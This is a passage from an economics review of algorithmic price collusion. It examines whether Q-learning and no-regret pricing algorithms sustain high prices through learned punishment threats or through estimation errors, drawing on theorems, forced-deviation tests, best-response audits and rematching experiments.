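3. The sellers price high after two high prices, stay there, and have reached win-stay-lose-shift.

Neither seller ever undercuts the other along this route, because both prices come from one table. The sellers learn to cooperate, but they never visit the rows that follow an undercut, so the low price that punishes an undercut is left over from the starting table rather than learned.

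Bertrand and colleagues extend the proof to sellers that explore. If the exploration rate and learning rate are small enough, the sellers reach a cooperative strategy with probability as close to one as desired. In this theorem, cooperative strategies include win-stay-lose-shift and the alternating strategy of the second phase.

The optimism has to fall within certain limits. With the standard market's profits and a discount factor of 0.95, the high-price entry must start between 4.458 and 5.575 in the row after two low prices, and between 5.575 and 6.750 in the row after two high prices. The standard simulation starts with 4.555 in both rows, which is too low for the row after two high prices. The theorem shows one way learning can lead to a punishing rule, but it does not explain the 41 percent of runs in which two separate tables reached such a rule.

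### Which outcomes can learners reach?

Other theorems describe only where learning can end. The classical folk theorem shows that patient players can support a wide range of outcomes with threats. *Reinforcement Learning, Collusion, and the Folk Theorem* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb, 2024) obtains a similar result for learners that gradually adjust their strategies toward higher profit. The 2026 revision, *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, adds Possnig as an author and extends the result to Q-learning.

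The theorem concerns strict equilibria, in which any change of strategy makes a player worse off, and strategies that depend on a limited number of past periods. If the learners begin close enough to such an equilibrium and adjust in small steps, they can converge to it. Because the equilibrium is strict, a small change in the rival's strategy leaves the best response unchanged, so each learner moves back towards the equilibrium. If the players are patient enough, these equilibria cover a range of profits like that of the folk theorem, including collusive ones.

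The result is local. It establishes that learners near a punishing equilibrium can settle there, but not how often learners that start from random pricing come near one. That depends on the size of each equilibrium's basin of attraction (the set of starting points from which learning leads to it), which Askenazi-Golan and her co-authors leave as an open problem.

*Reinforcement Learning and Collusion* (Possnig, 2024) studies actor-critic learners. The critic estimates the long-run value of each action, and the actor is a policy that moves in small steps, with some random noise, towards the action with the highest estimate. Possnig shows that in the long run the policies follow a differential equation in which each seller moves towards its best response. The learners settle with positive probability on an equilibrium that is stable under this equation, meaning that small disturbances die out,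 but never on one from which some small disturbances grow.

Possnig applies this to two firms that choose quantities and see a market price that also moves by chance. Without memory, the learners converge to the competitive quantity with certainty. With memory, the outcome depends on what they remember:

- *Whether last period's price was above or below a fixed cutoff.* The competitive outcome remains stable whenever it was stable without memory.
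- *Which of two phases the market is in.* A price above the cutoff keeps the market in its current phase, and a price below it switches the phase. The competitive outcome can now be unstable, so that the firms never learn it, while an equilibrium with low output in one phase and high output in the other can be stable.

The two-phase equilibrium resembles Abreu's stick and carrot. A low price during the collusive phase starts the punishment, and the firms can return to collusion only after they produce enough to push the price below the cutoff. Punishment under win-stay-lose-shift also ends once the firms have carried it out.

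Possnig's theorems assume that all learners observe the same finite set of states and can get from any state to any other. They also assume that best responses change smoothly near the equilibrium, the policies stay within bounds, and the learning steps shrink at a suitable rate. The most demanding assumption is that the critic's estimates become accurate faster than the actor moves. Den Boer and colleagues' sellers fail largely because their tables lag behind a changing rival, a problem this assumption removes. The theorems also assume continuous actions, so they don't cover ordinary Q-learning tables.

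### High prices with and without punishment

*Learning to Charge More* deals with ordinary Q-learning tables and any finite set of prices. Its sellers explore until a deadline, tending to pick prices with higher entries, and from then on always choose the highest entry. The main theorem gives two conditions on the tables at the deadline under which all sellers charge the same high price for ever:

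1. The high price has the highest entry both in the current row and in the row that follows high prices by everyone.
2. In the latter row, no other price has an entry above the value of charging the high price for ever, which is 6.750 in the standard market.

Both conditions can hold even if undercutting is profitable, because they depend only on the sellers' estimates of its profit. The sellers never undercut after the deadline, so they never test those estimates. The theorem assumes a stable market, a learning rate that does not fade too quickly, and a high price that earns every seller more than the competitive price does. It also covers exploration that fades instead of stopping, as it did in the 2020 experiment, provided it fades fast enough.

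What the sellers would do after a price cut depends on the rest of the table. The paper gives separate conditions for three cases, assuming in each that everyone charged the high price in the last period of exploration:

- *Naive collusion.* The high price ranks first in every row, so nobody punishes anything. This is not an equilibrium unless the high price is already one in a single round.
- *Permanent retaliation.* The high price ranks first after high prices by everyone, and the competitive price ranks first in every other row. This is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if the sellers are patient enough.
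- *Increasing prices.* Any unexpected set of prices sends everyone to the competitive price, from which they climb back in steps. This looks more like the gradual recovery in the fifteen-price experiment, but the paper does not prove that it is an equilibrium.

All three strategies produce the same constant high price. They differ only in rows that the sellers no longer visit, so researchers cannot identify the strategy from a price record that contains no deviations.

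The paper also proves that sellers reach the high price with positive probability even if every entry starts at zero. The proof uses the case where every seller happens to pick the high price in every exploratory period, and no punishment forms in that case. For two sellers with fifteen prices, the guaranteed probability is at most 1 in 50,625. The same argument applies to the competitive price, so the result shows that naive collusion can happen but not how common it is.

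A second proof, for random starting tables, requires the learning rates during exploration to add up to less than 0.25. At the standard rate of 0.15, the sum exceeds that limit after two periods.

Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA*, come closest to measuring how likely each outcome is. In their algorithm, sellers hold their behaviour fixed for a long batch of periods while they learn, then move part of the way towards what they have learned. Each seller therefore learns against a rival whose behaviour stays fixed during the batch. Sellers never stop exploring. The proof of convergence requires long enough batches and a game in which sellers can reach an equilibrium from any starting point by switching to best responses one at a time.

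Researchers have calculated bounds on the basins of attraction of permanent retaliation and always charging the low price, meaning the starting estimates from which sellers learn each strategy, in a prisoner's dilemma with a simplified two-state memory. The size of each basin depends on the gap between the estimated values of the best price and the alternative in the sellers' tables. Updating these estimates more slowly strengthens whichever equilibrium the gaps favour, so it can make either punishment or competition more likely, depending on the market.

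## Does the learned response actually deter a rival from cutting its price?

The forced-deviation test shows that a seller usually loses money if it cuts its price for one period and then goes back to its learned policy. Economists disagree about whether this shows deterrence. The price war that follows the cut may be a threat that keeps both sellers from undercutting, or it may be what happens after any disturbance, and a better-planned price cut would be profitable.

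### Genuine and spurious collusion

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call collusion *genuine* if sellers keep prices high because retaliation would outweigh the gain from a cut, and *spurious* if they do so because they have missed an opportunity to earn more.

They argued that the way sellers explore determines which kind emerges. In their test market, the two products are identical, a unit costs 1 to make, and customers will pay up to 2. One group of sellers tried random prices less and less often, as in the 2020 experiment. The other group never priced at random. It used optimistic initialization, which means its table entries started too high, so each price in turn earned less than its entry predicted and the seller moved on to another.

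Without memory, the random explorers almost always settled on 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, while the optimistic sellers settled on much higher prices. Calvano and colleagues then gave the sellers one period of memory and varied the discount factor. The random explorers charged competitive prices when they were impatient and earned more than 80 percent of the monopoly profit when they were patient enough. The optimistic sellers charged high prices even with a discount factor near zero, when no future loss could have deterred them from cutting prices. In forced-deviation tests, random explorers that had learned to charge high prices punished price cuts, while optimistic sellers that charged high prices without memory or patience did not punish them.

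This is good evidence that high prices under random exploration depend on memory and patience, but weaker evidence that the sellers have nothing to gain by deviating, because the test for punishment was still the one-period price cut.

### Price wars after price increases

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that an aggressive price war also follows when a seller raises its price. They also found that sellers sometimes settle on outcomes worse than the competitive one and punish departures from them. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) reports the same average reaction to a price increase across 80 training runs, and calls it surprising because the rival could have kept its price and gained customers.

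A seller that raises its price alone needs no deterrent, because it loses profit and its rival gains. If one seller moves from 1.78 to 1.93 while the other stays at 1.78, the demand formula gives the first seller a profit of about 0.26 instead of 0.32, and the rival about 0.40. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced a seller up to the monopoly price in each of their 1,024 trained pairs. The rival cut its price in 960 of them, on average to about 1.51, even though the increase had benefited it.

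Calvano and colleagues replied to an earlier version of this finding in their 2023 paper. They argued that the collusion is still genuine, because textbook permanent retaliation also responds to price increases. So does win-stay-lose-shift, which punishes any difference in price. Epivent and Lambin accept that an equilibrium can contain such behaviour. But Calvano and colleagues called it "puzzling" that sellers would learn it by trial and error, and left the question to further research.

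The reply is correct in theory, but the finding weakens the evidence that the agents react to undercutting. A price war after a price cut looks less like such a reaction if a price increase also leads to a price war.

### A one-sided threat that passes the test

Den Boer and colleagues' example of a non-equilibrium pair that produces the same pattern uses the two-price game.

| Last period (own price, rival's price) | Seller 1 | Seller 2 |
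|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | high |
| high, low | high | low |
| low, high | low | high |
| low, low | high | high |

Suppose both sellers are pricing high and an experimenter forces seller 1 to price low for one period. In the next period, seller 1's own strategy keeps its price low, and seller 2 prices low in response. Both then return to the high price. Seller 1 gains 0.0304 in the period of the cut and loses 0.1146 in the next, so the cut is unprofitable at any discount factor above 0.2653. This example has all the features of the published pattern.

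Seller 2 has no reason to keep its price high. Seller 1 keeps pricing high after being undercut, so seller 2 could undercut it in every period and earn 0.3679 instead of 0.3375, or 9 percent more.

Forcing each seller in turn to cut its price would have revealed the problem with this pair. But the test still tries only a few deviations, while an equilibrium requires that no deviation is profitable. Calvano and colleagues had tried cuts lasting five periods as well as one-period cuts, and saw a similar price pattern. Den Boer and colleagues also wanted tests of permanent price increases and decreases.

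Critics also objected to the use of averages, since a smooth average could hide many sessions in which prices zigzagged. Later evidence on this point supports the original experiment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso examined their pairs of sellers one by one, and in 1,006 of 1,024 pairs both sellers returned to exactly the prices, or the cycle of prices, they had charged before the cut.

### The most profitable deviation

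Fifteen prices allow too many pairs of strategies to list, but one can still calculate the best reply to a particular strategy. Once a rival's policy is fixed, a seller faces 225 situations with fifteen choices in each, and every choice leads to a known profit and a known next situation. Dynamic programming can solve this problem. One version starts with a guess at each situation's value, then repeatedly replaces each guess with the highest available sum of the current profit and 0.95 times the value of the next situation, until the values stop changing. The result is the most that any strategy could earn against that rival, including plans that run over many periods.

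Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best response to the rival's learned policy for each of their 2,048 sellers. When they repeated the original one-period price cut, it was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs, and the deviating seller gained an average of 0.035 immediately but lost 0.208 afterwards. The best response, however, earned an average of 17.5 percent more than the seller's learned policy, with a median of 16.2 percent and a maximum of 93.7 percent. Only 124 sellers were already playing a best response, and both sellers were doing so in only one pair.

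In a pair that has settled at 1.78, each seller earns 0.322 per period, and a gain of 17.5 percent would raise that to an average of about 0.379. But the best price against a rival that stays at 1.78 earns only 0.354, so a gain that large is possible only if the rival sometimes charges more than 1.78. The deviating seller would have to choose prices that lead the rival's table to rows where the rival charges more than usual, and undercut it there. So the 17.5 percent probably measures both how mildly the rival punishes and how easily a planner could steer it.

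No pricing program of this kind calculates an exact best response to its rival's policy, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge. They use the figure to show how much profit the sellers leave unclaimed. A seller may still find some of that profit without exact calculation. Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, trained pairs of Q-learning sellers, froze one seller's strategy, and let the other start exploring again from scratch. The retrained seller learned a more profitable strategy than its previous one. When the frozen rival charged the competitive price, retraining brought no improvement.

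An ordinary Q-learning seller can find a better strategy, but it doesn't do so during the original training. Courthoud attributes this to the seller testing its strategy only against one-period deviations once exploration becomes rare. In the 2020 setting, the exploration rate after a million periods is 1.8 percent, so the chance that a seller randomly picks one particular price is about 1 in 800, and the chance that it picks two particular prices in a row is about 1 in 670,000. Such sequences were common earlier in training, but the rival had not yet settled on the policy that they would exploit.

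These results conflict with the 2020 experiment's conclusion that trained sellers offer very little scope for exploitation "no matter how smart the opponent is", but not with the finding that a simple price cut loses money.

### Half of the sessions, or almost none?

Calvano and colleagues found both sellers playing best responses on the path of play in 50.5 percent of sessions, but Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found this in only one pair out of 1,024. If the two teams measured the same thing, differences in training would have to explain the gap.

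They may not have measured the same thing. To check for best responses, Calvano and colleagues calculated the true value of every table entry by solving "a system of linear equations". A true entry is the current profit plus 0.95 times the value of the next row. The equations are linear if that value is what the seller would earn by continuing with its own learned policy, but not if it is the highest entry in the row, because taking a maximum is not a linear operation.

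In the second case, the check tests whether a seller could gain by charging a different price once and then returning to its learned policy. This is the forced-deviation test applied to every available price. A seller can pass it and still have a profitable plan involving several price changes, because its own learned policy may respond badly after the first cut. In game theory, if no single change is profitable in any situation, no longer plan is profitable either. Applying this rule requires checking every situation, including those the sellers never reach, and the 2020 sellers rarely passed that fuller check.

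Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read the 2020 calculation this way and conclude that the two results are consistent. The sellers could not profit from a single change on the path, but they could profit from a plan that left it.

The wording of the 2020 paper is not entirely clear on whether the calculation used the maximum. It also refers to "best responses to the rival's limit strategy" and to a formula that contains the maximum. If the calculation did use the maximum, about half of the sessions were true equilibria, and the average loss of 0.2 percent came from a single period's choice. A seller that repeated the same mistake in every period would lose about twenty times as much, because 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. That is roughly 4 percent of its discounted profit, still far less than 17.5 percent.

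Differences in training could explain part of the gap. In the audit's main population, every pair trained for two million periods and restarted from random prices every 10,000 periods. The original sellers trained in one unbroken run until their choices had been stable for 100,000 periods. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore trained five more pairs under the original rules. The one-period cut was unprofitable in all five, but the best strategy gained 10.4 percent on average.

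The 10.4 percent figure is more relevant for judging the 2020 experiment, but it comes from only ten sellers. Gains in the main population varied so widely that another five pairs could give a noticeably different average. The evidence that there is a gain is stronger than the evidence for its size, because Courthoud also found profitable strategies using a different method. Training more pairs under the original rules would show how many are true equilibria.

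### Sellers that meet a real punisher

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also tested whether the threat of permanent punishment deters trained sellers from undercutting a rival. They matched each seller with a scripted rival that charges a high, cooperative price until the seller undercuts it, then charges the competitive price permanently. Within four periods, 77 percent of the sellers had undercut this rival, and they never returned to cooperation.

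Lopes de Moraes and De Losso correctly conclude that the sellers have no working model of their opponent, but the same would be true of almost any seller with a frozen table. Such a seller responds only to the last pair of prices and cannot learn what kind of rival it faces. If the starting prices differ from those it settled on in training, it also begins in an unfamiliar row of the table, and unfamiliar rows usually lead to lower prices. Some of the undercutting may therefore have had nothing to do with the incentive to cheat. The test shows that the sellers did not learn a general rule against provoking punishment. The profit calculations are more direct evidence of whether they learned to avoid provoking their own partner.

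### Why prices always come back

When the agents' policies are frozen, each pair of prices leads to exactly one next pair. There are only 225 possible pairs, so prices must eventually settle or repeat in a cycle. All 225 starting points led to the same final prices or cycle for 89 percent of the audit's pairs of agents, close to the 92 percent of sessions in the 2020 experiment. In these markets, prices return to the same pattern after any disturbance, so a return to high prices after a forced cut need not reflect a decision to resume cooperation.

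To find out how much of this came from training, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso filled 1,024 pairs of tables with random numbers and disturbed them in the same way.

| | Trained pairs | Random tables |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbances followed by an exact return | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Average time to return, in periods | 5.1 | 14.1 |
| Average number of separate end points | 1.13 | 3.39 |
| Returns that ended at a price index above 0.3 | 94.2% | 68.2% |

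Prices return in most cases even when the tables contain no strategy. Training makes the return faster and nearly certain, and it raises the level at which prices settle.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso treat this as the pivotal test, and argue that if prices return after any disturbance, a punishment rule is not causing the return. But such a return is compatible with real deterrence. Two sellers that use win-stay-lose-shift go back to high prices within two periods from any combination of prices, yet with two prices and a discount factor of 0.95, that strategy is an equilibrium with a credible threat. The finding does show that the return is not evidence of deterrence. That evidence has to come from what the deviating seller loses before prices recover.

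In the audit, the learned policies were only weakly related to a seller's best single-period response to each rival price, with an average rank correlation of 0.18. This result calls for similar caution, because a rule that punishes does not have to follow the best single-period response either.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso showed that the sellers' tables could hold a proper punishment rule by writing two such rules into tables of the same size. Under the first rule, a seller charges the competitive price if its rival's last price was below a threshold, and a high price otherwise. Under the second, a seller also keeps charging the competitive price if its own last price was competitive, so its own past price records that punishment has begun. When a scripted rival undercut the seller for five periods, a seller using the first rule punished it for exactly five periods and then returned to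 the high price, while one using the second punished it permanently. One period of memory is therefore enough for a clear punishment rule, but the learned policies look much more erratic than either of these.

### Does this explain the overshooting?

After a cut from 1.78 to 1.74, prices moved further from their resting point before returning to it. Calvano and colleagues argued against a mechanical explanation because a stable system would not first move further away.

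That reasoning applies to smooth systems, and a table does not have to be smooth. The row for last period's prices of 1.74 and 1.78 is separate from the row for 1.78 and 1.78, and a seller's top-ranked price may be quite different in each. A small disturbance can therefore cause a large fall in price without any purpose behind it. This does not explain why unusual rows would favour low prices in particular.

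Sellers probably learn about those rows early, while their rival still prices mostly at random. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso observe that as exploration fades, play concentrates around the usual prices, so entries elsewhere in the table keep their starting values or are based on a few visits. According to den Boer and colleagues, the best price against a random rival is 1.58. This is one of the fifteen available prices, so the starting table ranks it first in every row.

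In the 2020 experiment, random exploration visited each table entry about 20 times, enough to replace nearly all of its starting value, but most of those visits came early. A visit is fully random only if both of last period's prices and the seller's current price were all picked at random. The frequency of such visits falls in proportion to e^(−3βt). With β = 0.000004, nine-tenths of them occurred before period 192,000, and until then the rival was still picking its price at random at least 46 percent of the time.

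Sellers trained this way would probably charge something near 1.58 after any unfamiliar pair of prices. The observed prices are close to that, at 1.54 to 1.56 after a cut from 1.78 and about 1.51 after an increase. This would explain why the size and direction of the disturbance matter so little, and why the deviating seller lowers its own price in the next period, before its rival has reacted.

Early learning does not explain the whole pattern. The observed prices are mostly a step or two below 1.58 on the price grid, which may reflect a learned response to low prices. The sellers must also have learned to raise prices again, because if every unusual row pointed to 1.58, they would stay there. Whatever their origin, the low prices reduce what the deviating seller can earn. Against a rival at 1.54, it can earn at most about 0.252 in that period, compared with 0.322 before the cut. Overshooting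 is consistent with punishment, but early learning could also produce most of it.

### Changing partners

If a seller has learned a punishment strategy of its own, some of its behaviour might persist when it is paired with a different seller. Three teams have tested this by pairing sellers that trained separately, a method called rematching.

In 2020, Calvano and colleagues matched trained sellers with new partners, with exploration off but learning still on. The average profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent, and they concluded that coordination was "almost completely pair-specific". As the sellers adapted to each other, profits recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time, and fully if exploration resumed. Recovery still took tens of thousands of periods, which would be several months for sellers that change prices every five minutes.

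Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, also switched learning off to test the trained policies. They used the same demand formula with twenty prices over a wider range. In training, the sellers reached profit gains of 70 to 87 percent. With new partners, the sellers earned competitive profits on average, and more time did not raise them. When the new partner also had different costs, the profit gain was on average 72 percent lower than in training.

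Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran the frozen test on the original fifteen prices, with 2,000 random matchings. The average price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, and prices were below the competitive level in 7.4 percent of the matchings. An index of 0.134 corresponds to a price of about 1.53, and two sellers that both charge 1.53 have a profit gain of about 22 percent. This agrees with the initial fall that Calvano and colleagues saw.

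Sellers whose old pairs had settled on the same price did no better, with an index of 0.138, so being used to different prices does not explain the result. Eschenbaum and colleagues show why by comparing two pairs that had reached the same high price in training. In one pair, every possible starting point led back to that price, while in the other some led elsewhere. When they matched a seller from each pair, play could end in several outcomes, none of which was the price both had charged before, because the sellers had learned different responses to other prices.

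The rematching results count only partly against punishment. As Eschenbaum and colleagues note, many different strategies can support the same high price in a repeated game, so two sellers with effective threats might still fail to coordinate. Similarly, *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) reports that the most successful Q-learning sellers had learned win-stay-lose-shift, but that results varied greatly when they faced people, who chose many different strategies. Rematching shows that the high price depends on the particular pair of sellers, but not whether a threat sustained it within that pair.

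Another experiment makes the connection between robustness and punishment look even weaker. Eschenbaum and colleagues trained sellers that could see only their own last price, so they could not have punished a rival's price cut. In markets with higher costs, these sellers also reached high profits, and changing their partner made almost no difference.

Courthoud ran the forced-deviation test on sellers of this kind, in a market with closer competition and five prices. The rival, unaware of the cut, kept its price unchanged. The deviating seller responded to its own low price by cutting further. It earned less than before for several periods, until it returned to the high price, even though no seller could retaliate.

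## Can prices stay high without any threat?

Courthoud found high prices among sellers that could not punish a rival, and so did Eschenbaum and colleagues. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), a survey, attributes the high prices in experiments to either programs that learn something like tit-for-tat or statistical mistakes. Researchers can now explain several of those mistakes step by step, and they have found a case in which prices stay high even though neither seller is making a mistake.

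### A wrong estimate that nobody corrects

In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) study a market small enough to work through by hand. Two sellers offer identical products that cost nothing to make, and each charges either 2 or 0.5. The total number of units sold is 3 minus the lower price. Customers buy only from the cheaper seller, or half from each if the prices match. The table gives a seller's profit.

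| | Rival charges 2 | Rival charges 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller charges 2** | 1 | 0 |
| **Seller charges 0.5** | 1.25 | 0.625 |

Charging the low price, 0.5, earns more than charging the high price, 2, whatever the rival does. Suppose that the sellers have no memory, care only about the current period and always charge the price with the higher table entry. Each seller's entry for the high price is 1, which is what it earns while both charge 2. Its entry for the low price is 0.94, the average profit from that price against a rival that picks at random. Both therefore keep charging 2, even though the low price would earn 1.25 against a rival charging 2.

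Both sellers charge 2 and earn 1, which leaves the entry for 2 unchanged. They never charge 0.5, so they never discover that its entry, 0.94, is too low, and the high price lasts forever. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium because each seller's estimates are wrong only for prices it never charges. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* suggests that trained sellers in the standard simulation end up in a similar position.

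Seller A is now forced to charge 0.5 for one period while both sellers keep learning, with a learning rate of 0.1. The last two columns show the entries for 2 and 0.5 at the end of each period.

| Period | A's price | B's price | A's entries | B's entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.000, 0.938 | 1.000, 0.938 |
| 1 | 0.5 (forced) | 2 | 1.000, 0.969 | 0.900, 0.938 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.900, 0.969 | 0.900, 0.969 |
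| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.900, 0.934 | 0.900, 0.934 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.900, 0.903 | 0.900, 0.903 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.900, 0.876 | 0.900, 0.876 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.910, 0.876 | 0.910, 0.876 |

The prices show a cut, a price war and a return to the high price. Seller A gains 0.25 in period 1 and loses 2.125 over the next four periods. But neither seller remembers the cut. Seller B charges 0.5 in period 2 because charging 2 has just earned it nothing. Both sellers go back to 2 once 0.5 has earned them less than expected.

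Freezing the tables, which turns learning off, distinguishes this pattern from punishment. Under this pattern, seller B would go on charging 2 after the cut, and seller A would keep its gain. In the audit, the sellers from the standard simulation still started a price war with their tables frozen, so their response must be part of the policies they had learned.

### Updating the prices a seller did not charge

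The error disappears if each seller also works out what it would have earned at the price it didn't charge. While both charge 2, the entry for 0.5 rises towards 1.25. It passes 1 in the third period, and both sellers switch to 0.5. The entry for 2 then falls towards zero, because a seller that charged 2 against a rival at 0.5 would sell nothing. Banchio and Mantegazza show that the sellers end up at the low price from any pair of starting entries.

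Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, had found the same contrast in simulations. They call learning *asynchronous* if a seller updates its estimated value only for the price it charged, and *synchronous* if it also updates its estimates for the other prices. In their market, as Banchio and Mantegazza describe it, a unit costs 2 to make, customers pay up to 10, and sellers choose among 100 prices. The two competitive outcomes are prices of 2.03 and 2.13. Short-sighted sellers with synchronous learning competed, while those with asynchronous learning could end up close to the monopoly price.

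*Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022) reports a similar result for programs that bid in auctions where the winner pays its own bid. When the programs could use the highest competing bid to update every entry, the seller's revenue rose to near the competitive level.

Synchronous learning requires more information than the basic method, because a seller has to know its rival's price and how customers would have responded if it had charged a different price. Pakes (2023) therefore limits the competitive result to "perfect" synchronous updating by sellers that give no weight to future profits.

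That restriction to short-sighted sellers matters when the contrast is used to test for punishment. If the rival does punish price cuts, an accurate estimate of what a cut earns has to include the later losses, so deterrence should still work once sellers have accurate long-run estimates. If the high price collapses at that point, it depended on sellers' mistaken estimates.

### Coupled estimates

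A seller that explores will sometimes try 0.5 and find that it earns 1.25, so the wrong estimate should not last. Banchio and Mantegazza show how high prices can persist anyway, in a repeating cycle:

1. Both sellers charge 2. Their rare experiments with 0.5 earn 1.25 and slowly lift the entry for that price above the entry for 2.
2. One seller switches to 0.5. The other now earns nothing and soon switches as well.
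3. Both earn 0.625. They charge 0.5 almost every period, so its entry falls quickly. They rarely try 2, so its entry stays close to what it was when both charged 2.
4. The entry for 0.5 falls below the entry for 2, and both sellers return to the high price at almost the same time.

Each seller is in effect comparing 1, its profit when both charge 2, with 0.625, its profit when both charge 0.5. It should hold its rival's price fixed, comparing 1 with 1.25 if the rival charges 2, or 0 with 0.625 if the rival charges 0.5. The low price earns more in both cases. The sellers experiment independently, but their estimates move together because each seller's profit depends on both prices. Banchio and Mantegazza call this *spontaneous coupling*.

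This happens because sellers learn about their two prices at different speeds. At an exploration rate of 10 percent, a seller updates the entry for its preferred price in 95 percent of periods and the other entry in only 5 percent, though more exploration narrows this gap.

Banchio and Mantegazza calculate how much exploration is enough in an investment game that is also a prisoner's dilemma. Two players with $2 each choose whether to put their money into a shared pool, which grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, before they split it equally. Keeping the money always earns a player 2 − g more than investing it. Coupling can last only if the exploration rate is below

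1 − √((2 − g)/g).

If g is 1.8, the threshold is 0.67, far above the rates of 0.1 or less that researchers usually choose. Below the threshold, some starting tables lead to coupling and others to both players keeping their money. Coupled players invest at least half the time.

The proof treats learning as a smooth process and assumes that both players start with the same entries. In simulations without the second assumption, play became chaotic but cooperation was about as frequent.

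Coupling can also lead agents to divide a market. In another simulation, two advertisers chose which of three search keywords to bid on: their own brand name, the rival's, and a neutral one. Bidding on all three was always at least as profitable as any other choice. But in 18 of 50 runs, each advertiser learned not to bid on the rival's brand name, which doubled their expected profit from 0.3 to 0.6 per round.

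Banchio and Mantegazza argue that the outcomes of coupling look the same as those of a cartel whose members cannot observe each other perfectly, as in Green and Porter's model, where price wars also recur. An experimenter with access to the programs can tell the two apart, because coupling depends on continued learning and stops when the tables are frozen. It also disappears if sellers update all their entries at the same rate.

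Coupling also requires no memory. In the 2020 experiment, sellers without memory earned little more than the price grid guaranteed, so this simple form of coupling probably explains little of that result. Banchio and Mantegazza expected memory to make collusion considerably stronger.

### Experiments in step, and too few experiments

Coupled sellers experiment at random and independently. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021) found high prices with an algorithm that does not randomize, called upper confidence bound. It charges the price for which estimated profit plus a bonus is highest, and the bonus is larger for prices it has seldom tried. The algorithm sets prices as if the seller had no rival.

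*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) explains why two identical algorithms of this kind can end up with high prices. The algorithms experiment with the same prices in the same periods, so neither observes the profit from undercutting the other. In the two-price market, each would learn that a price of 2 earns 1 and a price of 0.5 earns 0.625, so it would choose 2.

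Anything that makes the sellers' experiments less synchronized should weaken this effect. An experimenter could start one seller later or add random differences to the sellers' profits, neither of which would remove the threat of retaliation.

Abada and Lambin (2023) attribute the high prices to too little exploration. According to a summary by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, the sellers in that work do not retain enough information about the past to make threats, and they reach high prices if their ability to explore is limited but not if they have full computing capacity. Letting the sellers explore more would test this explanation. Prices should fall if the sellers had overlooked a profitable price cut, whereas effective punishment would make more of those experiments unprofitable.

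*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* helps judge how much of the result in the standard simulation could come from too little exploration. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased the number of available prices from 15 to 200 but kept the sellers' training time the same. The average price index fell from 0.64 to 0.23, and nearly every pair ended at the same level.

With 200 prices, a seller's table has 8 million entries. Training lasts two million periods and updates one entry in each, so at least three-quarters of the entries keep their starting values. An index of 0.23 corresponds to a price of about 1.58, which has the highest value in the standard starting table. These sellers probably charge it because they have learned very little. Their prices are supracompetitive without any threat, but the increase is only about a third as large as with 15 prices. Lack of exploration alone is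 therefore unlikely to explain the larger increase.

### High prices when neither seller makes a mistake

All the sellers so far could have earned more by charging a different price. *Regret* measures how much more. After T rounds, it is

regret = profit from the best single price in hindsight − profit actually earned,

where the calculation keeps the rival's prices as they were. If a seller earned 40 over 100 rounds and the best single price would have earned 45, its regret is 5, or 0.05 per round. A *no-regret* algorithm guarantees that regret per round shrinks towards zero in the long run, whatever the rival does. The two sellers that charge 2 for ever fail this test, because each has a regret of 0.25 in every period.

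Arunachaleswaran and colleagues ask what happens if one seller, the learner, uses a no-regret algorithm and the other draws its price from a fixed probability distribution in every round. The second seller's prices do not depend on anything the learner does, so they cannot serve as a threat. In the main version of the market, one buyer buys from the cheaper seller at any price up to 1 and production costs nothing, so the monopoly price is 1 and the competitive price is close to zero.

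If the second seller draws its prices from an unchanging lottery, some single price earns the learner the most. The no-regret guarantee means the learner earns almost as much as it would by always charging that price, so it must charge a best response in nearly every round. The second seller can then choose a lottery to which the best response is a high price.

The second seller can keep prices high even by setting its price at random. If it picks any price between 0 and 1 with equal probability, a learner that charges p makes a sale with probability 1 − p and earns p × (1 − p) on average. The learner's best price is 0.5, which earns it an average of 0.25. The second seller makes a sale whenever its price is below 0.5 and earns an average of 0.125. The buyer pays 0.375 on average, whereas competition would have pushed the price almost to zero.

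A better lottery has a 37 percent chance of charging close to 1. Otherwise it draws a price between 0.37 and 1, weighted so that the overall chance of exceeding any price p in that range is 0.37/p. The learner then earns about 0.37 at every price in the range, and a tiny adjustment to the lottery makes a price just below 1 the most profitable. The learner makes 37 percent of the sales at almost the monopoly price. The second seller makes the rest at an average price of 0.58 and also earns about 0.37 per round.

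The average price is 2/e, or about 0.74. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed the same figure for grids of up to 200 prices. They proved a much weaker result, that the crude lottery guarantees the second seller at least 0.0096 per round in the long run, however fine the price grid.

The result is stronger if the learner also has no *swap regret*, meaning that it could not have gained by replacing every use of one price with another. Then, with the right lottery, neither seller can gain more than a vanishing amount per round by switching to any other algorithm. Most trained Q-learning sellers in the audit could have gained far more than that. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues conclude that high prices need neither threats nor a failure to optimise, contrary to the usual view among economists.

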